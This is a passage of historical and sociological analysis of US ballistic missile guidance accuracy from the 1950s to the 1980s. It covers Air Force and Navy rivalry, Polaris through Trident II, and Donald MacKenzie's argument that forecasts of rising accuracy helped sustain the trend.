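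Multiple warheads made accuracy more valuable. McNamara had limited the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, fewer than the Air Force wanted, and MIRVs allowed the same number of silos to cover more targets, but each warhead had to be much smaller. Minuteman II carried one warhead of about 1.2 megatons, and Minuteman III carried three of about 170 kilotons. With Minuteman II's CEP of 670 metres, each small warhead would have had only 27 per cent of the large one's lethality (yield^(2/3)/CEP²). With a CEP of 365 metres, in the middle of the estimates for 1975, it had about 92 per cent.

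James Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND before becoming Secretary of Defense in 1973, gave accuracy a public rationale. In January 1974 he announced that the United States would plan for limited nuclear options, and President Nixon signed the directive a week later. By then the Soviet Union had at least as many long-range missiles as the United States. Schlesinger thought it was hard to believe that an American president would answer a small nuclear attack by destroying Soviet cities, since the Soviet Union could then destroy American ones. He wanted the president to be able to order a small, selective strike that would leave both sides with a reason to stop. A more accurate warhead could have the same effect on its target with a smaller explosion, and so kill fewer people nearby.

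This argument supports some accuracy, but it doesn't require as much as the Air Force went on to seek. Many targets for a limited strike, such as airfields and oil refineries, are soft. A 170-kiloton explosion produces 5 psi of blast overpressure at about 3.4 kilometres, about nine times Minuteman III's CEP in 1975, so the existing missile could already hit such targets. Only silos and buried command posts required more accuracy. Schlesinger wanted to be able to attack these too, partly so that the Soviet Union would not be the only country able to do so. Some senators objected, but the Air Force received money to improve Minuteman III's guidance.

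The doctrine also came too late to have started the trend. The Air Force had chosen PIGAs for Minuteman III in the 1960s, and its Strategic Air Command had been asking since 1971 for a larger and more accurate missile, which became MX. Schlesinger's options gave officials a respectable reason to fund work that was already under way.

MX's guidance unit, the Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere, began at Draper's laboratory as the FLIMBAL, a ball of instruments that floated in fluid inside a shell, without gimbals. According to *Inventing Accuracy*, its supporters kept the project alive in the early 1970s as a device for measuring the accuracy of other missiles, because asking for it as a way to improve accuracy would have been politically awkward. Northrop assembled the finished sphere from some 19,000 parts. Each sphere had three accelerometers, which could cost $300,000 apiece.

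According to published accounts, the sphere drifted by about fifteen millionths of a degree an hour. By the error budget in the previous section, this would add only about five centimetres to the miss, compared with 30 metres for the gyroscopes of 1949. The benefit came before launch, while the missile was waiting. A hundred-metre system could tolerate an initial heading error of about 0.0005 degrees. A gyroscope of 1949 quality would build up that much error in three minutes, and the sphere would take more than thirty hours. The missile could therefore keep its own heading without frequent checks against an outside reference, which was attractive when the Air Force still hoped to move MX from place to place.

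By most other standards, the sphere was a poor choice. Northrop fell so far behind in delivering guidance units that in 1987 several MX missiles stood in their silos without them. The ordinary Minuteman III was already within about a factor of two of MX's accuracy. An organisation that cared mainly about having working missiles might have stopped there, as the Navy had shown.

### Why the Navy aimed Polaris at cities

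The Navy had once been the service that wanted precision. In 1949, during a bitter fight over the defence budget, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie told Congress that the Air Force's plan to bomb cities was immoral and militarily unsound. Naval officers preferred to use nuclear weapons against submarine pens, ports and airfields. Many of them disliked ballistic missiles, which they saw as a means of killing civilians and a threat to funding for aircraft carriers.

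According to the Cato Institute (2013), the Air Force's budget grew from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, mostly at the expense of the Army and Navy, because President Eisenhower was holding down total military spending. He relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer Soviet aggression with an overwhelming nuclear attack, so a service with no part in that attack had a weak claim on the budget.

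In 1955 a committee under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, based on land or at sea. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* credits Killian's committee and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new head of the Navy, with creating the case for a submarine missile, despite doubts among submariners. Burke set up a separate organisation, the Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn. Its members worked on Saturdays and many Sundays, and had good reason to fear the project would be cancelled.

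Raborn at first proposed an accurate missile. In January 1957 he told the National Security Council that Polaris could destroy even very hard targets, and his engineers were considering a star tracker to help it do so. He wanted partly to win over naval aviators by promising to clear away Soviet air defences before their carriers attacked. The Council gave Polaris a lower funding priority than the other long-range missiles. That same month, civilian analysts working for the Navy proposed that Polaris should instead deter war by threatening cities, above all Moscow, for which a CEP of four miles would be enough. Burke ordered Raborn to base the missile on their study. The star tracker disappeared from the design, and by May the Secretary of Defense was calling Polaris a more desirable weapon and recommending the highest priority for it.

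Four miles was a large error to allow, even against a city. By the formula from the first section, a 600-kiloton warhead with that CEP would have only about a one-in-three chance of bringing down most of the houses at its aim point, although a miss would still do terrible damage somewhere in a city the size of Moscow. The Navy's first requirement put deployment by the early 1960s ahead of any aspect of performance. The missile that went to sea in November 1960 had less range and yield than the Navy had wanted.

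By late 1957 naval officers had built a theory of deterrence around this modest weapon. They argued for "finite deterrence", a small force that could survive any attack and destroy enough of Soviet society to make aggression pointless, and contrasted it with Air Force "overkill". A submarine that could survive for weeks did not need to fire first or quickly, and after a Soviet attack many of the silos it might have aimed at would be empty. The theory also suited the equipment, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and a submarine on patrol could not easily receive the prompt, detailed orders that a strike on Soviet missiles would require.

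In 1959 the Navy argued that the ability to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that 45 Polaris submarines would "come close" to providing it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. If the government had accepted this, the Air Force would have lost much of its case for more bombers and ICBMs. Officials who wanted to save money liked the proposal, but the administration judged it too risky.

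The Air Force asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to put the Polaris submarines under Strategic Air Command. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls that his superior told him to forget his other duties and concentrate on this argument, which the Air Force had to win. Under the eventual compromise, the Navy kept the submarines. In 1960 the government created a joint staff to choose targets for both services' strategic weapons and made the head of Strategic Air Command its director.

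These events support Spinardi's explanation in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (1990) that the Navy designed Polaris to be accurate enough for cities but not for silos so that it would not compete with the Air Force. A Polaris that could destroy silos would have duplicated the Air Force's work, and done it less well for many years. It might also have strengthened the case for putting the submarines under an Air Force commander. With a missile for retaliating against cities, the Navy had a role that only it could fill.

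### Draper's warning

Draper thought this was a mistake. In 1959 he warned the Navy that submarine missiles would be "handicapped in competition for national support" if they were less accurate than land-based missiles. He assumed that the services would compete on accuracy and that Congress and the president would reward the winner. He also needed work for his laboratory, which was already building Polaris's guidance.

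In October 1959, by the Draper account, he predicted that accuracy in the next generation of submarine missiles would require knowing the firing position to within 0.025 miles, or about 40 metres. The submarines were using an inertial navigation system from Autonetics, and Draper persuaded the Navy to pay for an improved one. The new system did well in sea trials in 1964, but the Navy decided to keep the equipment it had.

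This was sensible on the Special Projects Office's assumptions. If a missile's other errors amounted to 900 metres, an independent position error of 40 metres would raise the total to only 901, and even one of 300 metres would raise it to 949. Forty-metre navigation would matter only if every other part of the missile improved as well, and the office did not want to begin that effort. It treated accuracy as a goal and would not let a shortfall delay deployment, because a firm requirement would have allowed one subsystem to hold up all the others.

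The office rejected Draper's reasoning throughout the 1960s, and for a time events favored its position. The Navy received the money for 41 Polaris submarines. The improved Polaris A3, which entered service in 1964, carried three warheads that landed in a pattern around one target. Spreading 600 kilotons over three explosions damages about as much of a city as a single one-megaton bomb, but is useless against a silo. The engineers chose the arrangement for its range and its effect on defended cities.

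A3 was nevertheless more accurate than its predecessors, a gain nobody had asked for. Earlier Polaris missiles ended their thrust by blowing open vents at the front of the upper stage, and the escaping gas disturbed the warhead. A3 pushed its small warheads out sideways, which avoided this. The Navy put A3's CEP at about half a mile. An earlier figure was 1.2 miles, but some of the difference came from a more favourable way of calibrating the measurements.

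### A star for Poseidon

The Navy was divided over accuracy. A faction in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the "Great Circle Group", believed the Navy should be able to do everything the Air Force could. Spinardi names Rear Admiral George Miller and Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, as leading advocates of counterforce. MIRVs, or independently targeted warheads, encouraged them. In November 1964 the Department of Defense approved a larger submarine missile with MIRVs, and President Johnson announced it in January 1965 as Poseidon. The Pentagon wanted Poseidon to be considerably more accurate, so that it could attack hard targets as well as many soft ones.

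The Special Projects Office chose a small re-entry vehicle called the Mark 3. A missile could carry ten or more of them, enough to overwhelm Soviet defences around a city. The alternatives included the Air Force's Mark 12 and the larger Mark 17, which would have been much better against silos. Miller's allies protested that choosing the Mark 3 gave up the Navy's chance to compete. Senior officials supported them, but the Special Projects Office controlled the design.

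Better guidance could still improve accuracy. Kearfott, a New Jersey maker of gyroscopes and other guidance instruments, proposed stellar-inertial guidance, in which the missile would sight a star after leaving the atmosphere and correct its course. This was especially promising for submarines because sighting a star can reveal errors already present at launch.

The geometry is simple if we ignore the Earth's rotation during the flight and irregularities in its gravity. Before launch the guidance platform settles level with the true local horizontal. If the submarine is a kilometre from where its crew believes, the platform is tilted by a kilometre divided by the Earth's radius, or about 32 seconds of arc, relative to the angle the computer expects. The missile will fly exactly the planned trajectory, but with the whole trajectory turned by that angle about the Earth's centre. An error in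 heading also turns the trajectory, this time about a vertical line through the launch point. For a total turn through a small angle θ:

miss = Rθ sin α

Here R is the Earth's radius and α is the angle between the axis of the turn and the line from the Earth's centre to the target. A turn of one second of arc produces a miss of at most 31 metres.

If the platform has turned out of alignment, the star appears slightly out of place in the star tracker, and the size of the shift reveals the turn. A single star cannot reveal a turn about the line of sight to it, because that turn does not move the star in the field of view. A second star would reveal it, but is not needed if the first is directly above the target, because a turn about the line through the target causes no miss. One well-chosen star can therefore correct all the errors in position and heading that matter at the target. In practice,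 a suitable bright star is rarely in exactly the right place, so the correction is incomplete. The sighting also does not correct errors in the boat's speed, the accelerometers or re-entry.

Kearfott offered the Navy a star tracker that would avoid much of the expense of perfect submarine navigation. The Special Projects Office still resisted, since the tracker added cost, weight and another device that could fail. According to Spinardi, the Navy agreed to develop it only under pressure from the Department of Defense, which wanted the accuracy. Once the new guidance was expected to make even the Mark 3 useful against some hard targets, the office had another reason to dismiss the Mark 17.

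In 1969 officials in the Nixon administration publicly defended the new guidance for Poseidon, which drew the attention of members of Congress who feared that it would give the United States the means for a first strike. The administration cancelled it in December. Naval leaders hardly objected, because the request for it had come from the Pentagon. Poseidon entered service in 1971 with inertial guidance alone.

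### Trident I and the argument from range

Three years before that cancellation, the Pentagon had begun a study called STRAT-X to compare possible future missiles. One result was a plan for a submarine missile with a much longer range, which became Trident I. The longer range would let submarines hide in far more of the ocean and still reach their targets. Poseidon could fly about 4,600 kilometres and Trident I about 7,400.

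Range makes every guidance error worse. The equation for a coasting body in the previous section shows by how much, if the missile takes the path that needs the least energy:

| | Poseidon, 4,600 km | Trident I, 7,400 km |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at cut-off | 5,700 m/s | 6,650 m/s |
| Miss caused by an error of 1 m/s in speed | 2.3 km | 3.9 km |
| Miss caused by a heading error of 0.01 degree | 0.7 km | 1.0 km |

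With the same instruments as Poseidon, Trident I would have missed by roughly one and a half times as much because of its longer range. Its submarines would also patrol a wider area of ocean, further from well-surveyed waters. The Navy asked for a missile about as accurate at the new range as Poseidon was at the old one, and it could now justify a star sighting as a way to maintain accuracy rather than improve it.

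This satisfied people with different aims. The Special Projects Office, by then renamed the Strategic Systems Project Office, could present stellar-inertial guidance as part of a safer submarine. Spinardi reports that some civilian officials supported the missile because they saw longer range as a way to pursue counterforce without scrutiny from Congress. When fired from less than its full range, Trident I would be more accurate than Poseidon because of the star sighting. Stellar-inertial guidance had provoked a public argument in 1969, but it went into service in 1979 with much less trouble.

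The Pentagon and the agency that designed nuclear warheads also pressed for Trident I to carry a new warhead of about 100 kilotons instead of Poseidon's 40-kiloton Mark 3. The Navy's office would have preferred to keep the Mark 3 and save the money, but it eventually agreed. Trident I was still a poor weapon against modern silos, so the office had compromised without taking on the Air Force's mission of destroying them.

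### How Trident II became a silo-destroyer

Schlesinger wanted submarine missiles to be more accurate, and in 1973 he pressed Rear Admiral Levering Smith, who ran the Navy's missile office, about it. Smith's staff knew that test missiles landed some distance from their targets, but could not say with confidence which parts of the system were to blame. Without a reliable error budget, which estimates how much each part contributes to the miss, they could not promise to reduce the miss by a given amount.

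Their discussions led in 1974 to the Improved Accuracy Program. Schlesinger set no numerical requirement, and Smith committed the Navy to finding out what better accuracy would involve. Spinardi describes three options: signals from navigation satellites, a warhead that homed in on its target, and an improved form of stellar-inertial guidance. The Navy chose stellar-inertial guidance because it already understood the technique. This also kept the missile independent of satellites that an enemy might attack. Smith could support a programme of measurement without declaring that he wanted to destroy silos, but his successors used what the Navy learned from it to build a missile capable of destroying them.

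Demand for an accurate submarine missile grew from about 1976, and much of it came from the Air Force's difficulties with MX. MX was meant to destroy Soviet silos, but nobody could find a politically acceptable way to hide it from Soviet missiles. Submarines could hide, so if the Navy made its missiles as accurate as MX, the United States could have the same counterforce capability without the vulnerability. According to Spinardi, opposition to counterforce in Congress concentrated on MX, and many members were willing to support Trident II as the alternative. Some of them voted for silo-destroying warheads on submarines because they wanted to avoid basing such warheads on land.

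In October 1981 the Reagan administration committed to Trident II. By the mid-1980s Congress had appropriated more than $7 billion for it, after far less debate than MX had provoked. Legislators generally found it easy to approve research and development, and by the time they had to vote on production, many jobs and contracts depended on the missile. When the CBO (1986) studied the deployment plan in July 1986, hard-target capability had become a central topic of the analysis.

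Once the Navy accepted the mission, it pursued accuracy as thoroughly as the Air Force had. MacKenzie and Spinardi subtitled their second 1988 paper "Going for Broke". The designers adopted PIGAs, improved the star sensor, gave the submarines instruments to measure local gravity, and added a new 475-kiloton warhead. The table below uses rough published estimates and the formula from the first section to show how these changes affected a single reliable warhead aimed at a 2,000-psi silo.

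| Missile | In service from | Yield per warhead | Estimated CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 1971 | 40 kt | 460 m | 5% |
| Trident I | 1979 | 100 kt | 380 m | 13% |
| Trident II, smaller warhead | 1990 | 100 kt | 120 m | 75% |
| Trident II, larger warhead | 1990 | 475 kt | 120 m | 98% |

Better guidance accounts for most of Trident II's greater ability to destroy silos. Even with Trident I's warhead, Trident II would destroy most of the silos it aimed at. Putting the larger warhead on Trident I would have raised its chance of destroying a silo from 13 per cent to only about 32 per cent.

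### What rivalry explains

Rivalry with the Air Force is the best available explanation for the Navy's restraint, at least between 1957 and the early 1970s. Physical difficulty cannot be the whole reason, because the Navy's missile office declined improvements that were available or within reach, including Draper's tested navigation system and Kearfott's star tracker. National policy doesn't explain it well either. The Navy's choice of city targets fitted Eisenhower's strategy, but the office changed little when McNamara spoke in 1962 of sparing cities, and it resisted when the Pentagon asked for Poseidon to be accurate enough to destroy hardened targets.

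The office would have been somewhat cautious even without the rivalry. It had succeeded by keeping to its schedule and reusing what worked. Its engineers knew solid fuel and small warheads, and the missiles had to fit the launch tubes of submarines that the Navy had already paid for. Officials who objected to a star tracker on grounds of cost and reliability may have been sincere. Spinardi's interviews cannot fully separate these concerns from the rivalry, because people who look back on a successful programme tend to remember its compromises as a strategy.

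The main weakness of the rivalry explanation is that rivalry could just as easily have led to the opposite behaviour. The Great Circle Group was more concerned with the Air Force than anyone else was, and it wanted the Navy to compete directly on accuracy. The missile office wanted to avoid competing, and it prevailed because it controlled the design and had a secure mission. The advocates of competition could complain but could not change the missile. If Miller had been in charge of the programme in 1965, the same rivalry might have produced a Poseidon that carried the Mark 17 and could destroy silos.

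Rivalry may also have helped draw the Navy into counterforce later. By the late 1970s, a submarine missile that could destroy only soft targets risked losing money and attention to MX, much as Draper had predicted. There is less evidence for this than there is that rivalry helped lead the Navy to avoid counterforce earlier. Spinardi found that the Navy's interest in counterforce remained limited during the 1970s, and he attributes the change mainly to a wider shift among defence officials after the Soviet Union caught up in numbers of missiles. The pressure came first from Schlesinger, then from planners worried about vulnerable ICBMs, and finally from members of Congress looking for an alternative to MX. The Air Force's failure to find an acceptable way to base MX probably mattered more than any desire in the Navy to compete with it.

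Holding back had a limited effect on the Navy's accuracy figures. Its CEP fell from about 3.7 kilometres with the first Polaris to about 460 metres with Poseidon eleven years later, an eightfold improvement. Over a slightly longer period, the Air Force went from 2.3 kilometres with the inertial Atlas to between 300 and 430 metres with Minuteman III, a five- to eightfold improvement. The Navy started further behind, and some of its gains were easy, such as the sideways release of warheads on A3. Its engineers also had to keep longer ranges from reducing accuracy. The Navy's reluctance kept its missiles from threatening silos for three decades, but their CEP still fell steadily.

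## Why did rising accuracy look inevitable?

In 1969, while the US Senate was debating multiple warheads and defences against Soviet missiles, Jack Ruina testified that there was "no way to stop progress" in guidance. Ruina was an electrical engineer at MIT who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s. Gray (1977) quoted the remark in *The future of land-based missile forces*, and Donald MacKenzie took it from there as an example of what many people believed. When even a supporter of arms control with no stake in selling missiles thought the trend could not be stopped, there seemed little point in trying.

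Within months of Ruina's testimony, the Nixon administration cancelled the star tracker for Poseidon because members of Congress had objected to it, so politics did stop one improvement in guidance. The tracker returned ten years later on Trident I, and CEP kept falling in the meantime. Ruina correctly predicted that accuracy would keep improving, but his being right does not show what kept the trend going.

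### Natural trajectories

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several economists tried to explain why technical change so often continues in one direction. Orthodox theory held that firms choose whichever technology brings the most profit. Sidney Winter pointed out that no firm could do this, because finding out about the alternatives costs money, and a firm can't know whether the information is worth its price until it has it.

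Winter and his colleague Richard Nelson drew on Herbert Simon's argument that people in organisations look for a satisfactory result rather than the best possible one. In their account, firms follow routines as long as the results are acceptable. When the results disappoint, they look for alternatives close to what they already do. A drug company looks for a compound similar to its last success, and an aircraft designer changes a few elements of the last good aeroplane and works on the problems it left unsolved. Each result becomes the starting point for the next search, so the changes tend to add up in one direction. Nelson and Winter called this pattern a "natural trajectory". The economist Giovanni Dosi went further and wrote that an established path shows "a momentum of its own".

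MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, objects that "natural" can describe either what people do as a matter of course, as when the designers of one guidance set begin from the previous one, or what happens according to nature. The word "trajectory" encourages the second reading, because someone who throws a stone chooses its initial direction and physical forces determine the rest of its path. If technology worked like that, the Air Force could have chosen inertial guidance in the 1950s and technical facts alone would have determined how accurate it became.

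MacKenzie accepts that these patterns are real and have momentum, but he denies that the momentum is intrinsic. He thinks patterns of technical change persist "in part because technologists and others believe they will be persistent".

### How a forecast can come true

MacKenzie claims that forecasts of technical progress, unlike weather forecasts, can partly bring about what they predict. The usual example of such a self-fulfilling prophecy is a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once, causing it to fail.

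A missile programme takes longer than a bank run, and the belief that accuracy will rise has to pass through several stages before it affects accuracy. The first is a forecast from someone the sponsors trust. Charles Stark Draper supplied one when he insisted that he could beat the accuracy figure that von Neumann's committee wanted to relax. If officials believe the forecast, they award contracts, laboratories hire people, and young officers and engineers stake their careers on the next generation of instruments. The predicted figure then becomes a target in a specification, and with enough money and skill the engineers may well reach it. Their success adds another point to the graph of falling CEP, and the next forecast starts from that point.

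Minuteman III went through these stages in the 1970s. In 1975 the Air Force was paying for new guidance software that was predicted to give the missile a CEP of 180 to 240 metres, and by 1983 the published estimate was 185 metres. The improvement happened because the Air Force expected it and paid for it, but an observer who saw only the falling CEP might conclude that missiles become more accurate with age.

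People can also break the sequence, because a forecast matters only if it convinces those who control the budget and the design. The Navy's missile office declined to adopt Draper's improved submarine navigation system and never made his forecast of 40-metre navigation a requirement.

### The supercomputer that had to be ten times faster

Supercomputers are the clearest example of a forecast influencing design. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, according to MacKenzie, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly speed would rise. A common estimate was tenfold every five years, or about 58 per cent a year. Designers used such estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete with the ones their rivals were still developing.

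The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he began by deciding the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. He then asked an expert how much faster microchips were likely to become, and the answer was about four times. To get the remaining factor of 2.5, he planned to have several processors work on a problem at once. The expected rate of progress in microchips therefore determined the machine's internal structure.

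The forecast also held designers back. They could have tried to build the fastest computer possible, but everyone in the business thought a more ambitious speed target raised both the cost and the risk of failure. Few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. A designer aiming for a thirtyfold gain would have had trouble with managers and financiers, and one aiming for threefold would have expected to lose customers. When everybody aims at the same figure, few machines land far above or below it, which helps explain why such trends can be so regular.

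The evidence for this is good, but it rests mainly on one designer's account of his own reasoning. When MacKenzie wrote, he had not interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the designers of the Japanese machines. He inferred from other evidence that they reasoned similarly. The fourfold gain in chip speed also came from outside the supercomputer business (MacKenzie thinks Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of components on a chip, is partly self-fulfilling too). A shared expectation can determine how many processors a designer uses, but he still needs chips that work at the promised speed.

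Missile CEP halved about every five years on average between the inertial Atlas (2,300 metres in 1961) and MX (no more than 90 metres in 1986). But unlike supercomputer designers, missile designers do not seem to have worked to an agreed rate. They shared a looser expectation that the next missile would be considerably more accurate than the last.

### A trend that many people did not want

Everyone in the supercomputer business wanted faster computers, but many people did not want more accurate missiles, because they feared that accuracy would tempt one side to strike first. A prophecy can fulfil itself even when many people oppose the outcome, and MacKenzie compares missile accuracy with the replacement of manual work by machines. Workers often opposed mechanisation because they feared for their jobs and skills, and some managers disliked the expense and disruption. The argument that tended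 to win was that other firms and countries would mechanise anyway, so a firm that refused would go out of business. If enough managers accept this argument and mechanise, firms that refuse will go out of business, as the argument predicted.

MacKenzie argues that people who thought greater accuracy undesirable often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed that it was inevitable and, in particular, that no arms control agreement could stop it. He counts their silence as one of the causes of the trend.

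This is a reasonable inference, but it is harder to test than the supercomputer example, because nobody can measure how much opposition there would have been if people such as Ruina had thought it could work. The cancellation of Poseidon's star tracker shows that congressional objections could have an effect. But the office that ran the Navy's missiles had never much wanted the device and gave it up readily. A similar objection to an Air Force guidance system would have met far more resistance.

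### An institution rather than a force

MacKenzie also makes the argument in sociological terms, calling a technological trajectory an institution. He relies on the sociologist Barry Barnes, who thought all social institutions work somewhat like self-fulfilling prophecies. Money is the simplest case. A banknote is useful because people expect others to accept it, and they keep accepting it for the same reason.

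The comparison with money explains why a trend that people created can feel like an outside force to each of them. If one person stops believing in money, banknotes still buy as much as before. Similarly, an engineer who doubted that missiles needed to be more accurate could leave the laboratory, and another would take the job. A firm that offered the Air Force a guidance set no better than the last one would probably have lost the contract. The belief in rising accuracy also shaped budgets, specifications and promotions. *Inventing Accuracy* therefore calls the growth of missile accuracy an "institutionalized form of technological change".

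The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David showed a related effect. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because adoption brings experience and money for research. An early lead, whatever its cause, can then grow until no rival can catch up. David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considered inferior to its rivals. He argued that a system can win simply because buyers expect other buyers to choose it.

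Missile guidance fits this pattern fairly well. In the 1950s radio guidance was more accurate than inertial guidance, but the Air Force dropped radio for other reasons. Most of the money and talent for long-range guidance then went into gyroscopes and accelerometers, the instruments inertial guidance relies on. By the 1980s inertial guidance was far more accurate than the radio systems of the 1950s, so people could easily suppose it had replaced radio because it was inherently better. It may have been, but after decades of unequal spending we can't tell from the results alone.

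### Why the next step always seemed obvious

Engineers had another reason to feel that the technology determined what they worked on. They naturally concentrate on the part of a system that lags behind the rest, and once they have fixed it, another part becomes the one that lags. Hughes called the lagging part a "reverse salient", a term from military history for a section of a front line that has fallen behind.

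Suppose, for example, that engineers start with the simplified error budget given earlier for a missile with instruments of 1949 quality, and at each step cut the largest error to a tenth of its size. The total error is still the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

| Step | Largest remaining error | Total miss after the engineers cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,830 m |
| 1 | Initial heading, 1,110 m | 1,460 m |
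| 2 | Accelerometer, 1,070 m | 1,000 m |
| 3 | Re-entry, 930 m | 370 m |
| 4 | Gravity map, 320 m | 190 m |

At the start, few people would have paid for a better gravity map. After the third step, errors in the gravity map account for three-quarters of the sum of the squared errors, and making the map ten times more accurate cuts the total error by about 180 metres. After the fourth step, the initial heading is again the largest source of error, at 111 metres, and the engineers can repeat the process.

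To the engineers, each problem seems to arise from the hardware itself. People at a gyroscope laboratory can see that they should work on heading error next without having a theory of nuclear war. But engineers rank the errors in the error budget by metres of miss distance only because somebody has decided that miss distance is what matters. If the Air Force had ranked the parts of MX by price or difficulty of manufacture, the reverse salient would have been the costly guidance sphere. The engineers would then have spent the 1980s making a cheaper sphere, and that would also have looked like the obvious next step.

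### Aircraft that stayed at a mile an hour

Airlines and air forces ranked the problems differently. They also bought inertial navigation systems, which used the same physics as missile guidance and came partly from the same firms. *Inventing Accuracy* contrasts their market with the missile market. A typical aircraft system accumulated an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, and the figure stayed close to that for about twenty years, while the instruments became smaller, cheaper and more reliable.

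The makers had plenty of new ideas. Some replaced the floated gyroscope with the tuned-rotor gyroscope, whose wheel spins on a flexible joint and needs no surrounding fluid. Others developed the laser gyroscope, which has no spinning wheel. It sends two laser beams in opposite directions around a closed path. When the device turns, one beam travels slightly further than the other, and the difference gives the rate of turn. Laser gyroscopes made it practical to bolt the instruments directly to the aircraft and have the computer track direction, which removed the delicate platform and its gimbals. Buyers valued these large design changes mainly because they lowered the cost of owning the equipment.

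A navigation error of one nautical mile an hour corresponds to a gyroscope drift of roughly 0.017 degrees an hour. Bollay's company had measured slightly better gyroscopes in its laboratory in 1949. The MX sphere's reported drift was about a thousand times smaller than the aircraft figure. Somebody who looked only at airliners in 1980 would have seen no improvement in accuracy and might have concluded that inertial navigation had long since reached its physical limit.

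While other makers moved to simpler instruments, Draper's laboratory alone kept refining the floated gyroscope it had started with in the 1940s. It offered the finer instruments to airlines and for cruise missiles, but only the ballistic missile programmes would pay for extreme accuracy. An airline pilot who arrives over Europe seven miles from where the navigation system shows the aircraft can correct the error with radio beacons. American cruise missiles compared the ground below them with stored maps, so they too could manage with fairly ordinary instruments.

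The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that inertial instruments become more accurate by some logic of their own. The knowledge needed to build better ones existed, and a respected laboratory was trying to sell them, yet accuracy in aircraft still did not improve. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the role of belief. A critic could say that ballistic missiles needed more accuracy and aircraft did not, so each group of customers got the accuracy it wanted. MacKenzie would agree that the customers made the difference, but he would add that their requirements also need explaining. The Air Force came to want silo-destroying accuracy because of its doctrine, its rivalry with the Navy and assurances from people like Draper that such accuracy was possible.

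### The 1980s, when belief weakened

If expectations help to sustain a trend, the trend should falter when people stop expecting it to continue. In the 1980s, the people who knew missile guidance best began to doubt that accuracy would keep improving. *Inventing Accuracy* treats the MX missile's guidance sphere as the culmination of the trend and perhaps its end.

General John Hepfer, who had led the Air Force's work on MX, gave MacKenzie a technical reason. By then, he said, the error budget contained between 200 and 500 sources of error, all about the same size. There was no reverse salient left to attack. The arithmetic shows why this is so discouraging. If there are N independent errors of equal size e, then:

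total = √(N × e²) = e√N

If a missile's miss comes from N independent errors of equal size e, the total is e√N, and removing one error entirely reduces it to e√(N − 1). With 200 sources of error, that is a reduction of about 0.25 per cent, or 25 centimetres on a total miss of 100 metres. With 500 sources it is 0.1 per cent, or 10 centimetres. To halve the miss with 200 sources, the engineers would have to eliminate 150 of them or halve every one. In the 1949 error budget, by contrast, work on the initial heading alone took 370 metres off the total.

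Hepfer's count applies to one kind of design, and further gains were physically possible. The number of error sources depends partly on how finely engineers divide them. If 50 of the 200 came from one type of accelerometer, a new type could remove all 50 at once, for a gain of about 13 per cent. A warhead that homed in on its target during re-entry could make most of the earlier errors irrelevant. The Navy considered this option in the 1970s but chose star sighting instead. Continuing the trend in the 1980s would therefore have required a new and expensive approach, and someone who wanted it enough to pay for it.

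Another of MacKenzie's interviewees said of greater accuracy, "who needs it". The formula for the chance of destroying a silo supports him, at least for the targets planners had in mind around 1980. A half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 100 metres already has a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo. A CEP of 50 metres would raise this by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If one missile in ten fails on the way, these failures lower the chance of success about fifty times as much as the remaining inaccuracy does.

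Harder silos would change the answer. Leitenberg's figures imply that the same warhead has to land within about 170 metres to destroy a target hardened to 10,000 psi. The chance of doing so is about 87 per cent with a CEP of 100 metres and more than 99 per cent with a CEP of 50 metres. An Air Force officer who expected the Soviet Union to rebuild its silos to that standard could still have argued for another generation of guidance, so whether more accuracy was "needed" depended on a forecast about the other side's silos.

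The weakening of belief fits MacKenzie's account but does not prove it. Technical difficulty and lack of demand arrived together, and either could have slowed the trend without any change in expectations. A case in which people stopped expecting improvement while it was still easy and useful would be more convincing.

### Physics and the demand for counterforce

MacKenzie says that not every prophecy is self-fulfilling. In the 1960s many people in the aircraft industry expected that most long-distance passengers would soon fly faster than sound. Britain and France built Concorde on that expectation, but only their own national airlines bought it. Despite support from governments and engineers, supersonic travel failed to become the norm because of its fuel consumption, noise and cost. Missile guidance could have failed in the same way if nobody had reduced the friction in gyroscope bearings.

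MacKenzie thinks the economists he criticises were right to reject the idea that market demand can shape technology at will. He objects to the word "natural" because it discourages people from asking why a particular pattern persists. Economists and sociologists who regard a trend as a fact of nature will study its effects but not its causes.

He also does not argue that the guidance engineers invented the demand for counterforce. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground before it had any long-range missiles, and it would have wanted to destroy Soviet silos even if Draper had kept working on gunsights. The engineers influenced what the Air Force thought it could reasonably ask for. An officer planning attacks on silos in 1955 would have had to assume a miss of a mile or more and use very large bombs to make up for it. Because Draper and his colleagues had persuaded the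 Air Force that missiles would keep getting more accurate, its officers could plan for silo-destroying missiles well before any existed, and then ask Congress for the money to build them.

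## Would accuracy have risen whatever the institutions did?

*Inventing Accuracy* implies that missile accuracy would have improved less, or stopped improving, under different institutions. We can't observe a Cold War without Draper or Strategic Air Command, so we can only test this claim indirectly. Rival explanations predict different trends in accuracy for countries with other institutions and for the years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

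### Small improvements and faster computers

In 1978 the journalist Deborah Shapley wrote in *Science* about "technology creep", in which many small improvements to weapons, each too minor to attract political attention, add up to a new capability. Parts wear out or go out of production, and engineers replace them with current ones, which are usually better. The explanation therefore does not require technology to have a will of its own. Polaris A3 became more accurate in this way when its designers, for reasons other than accuracy, changed how it released its warheads.

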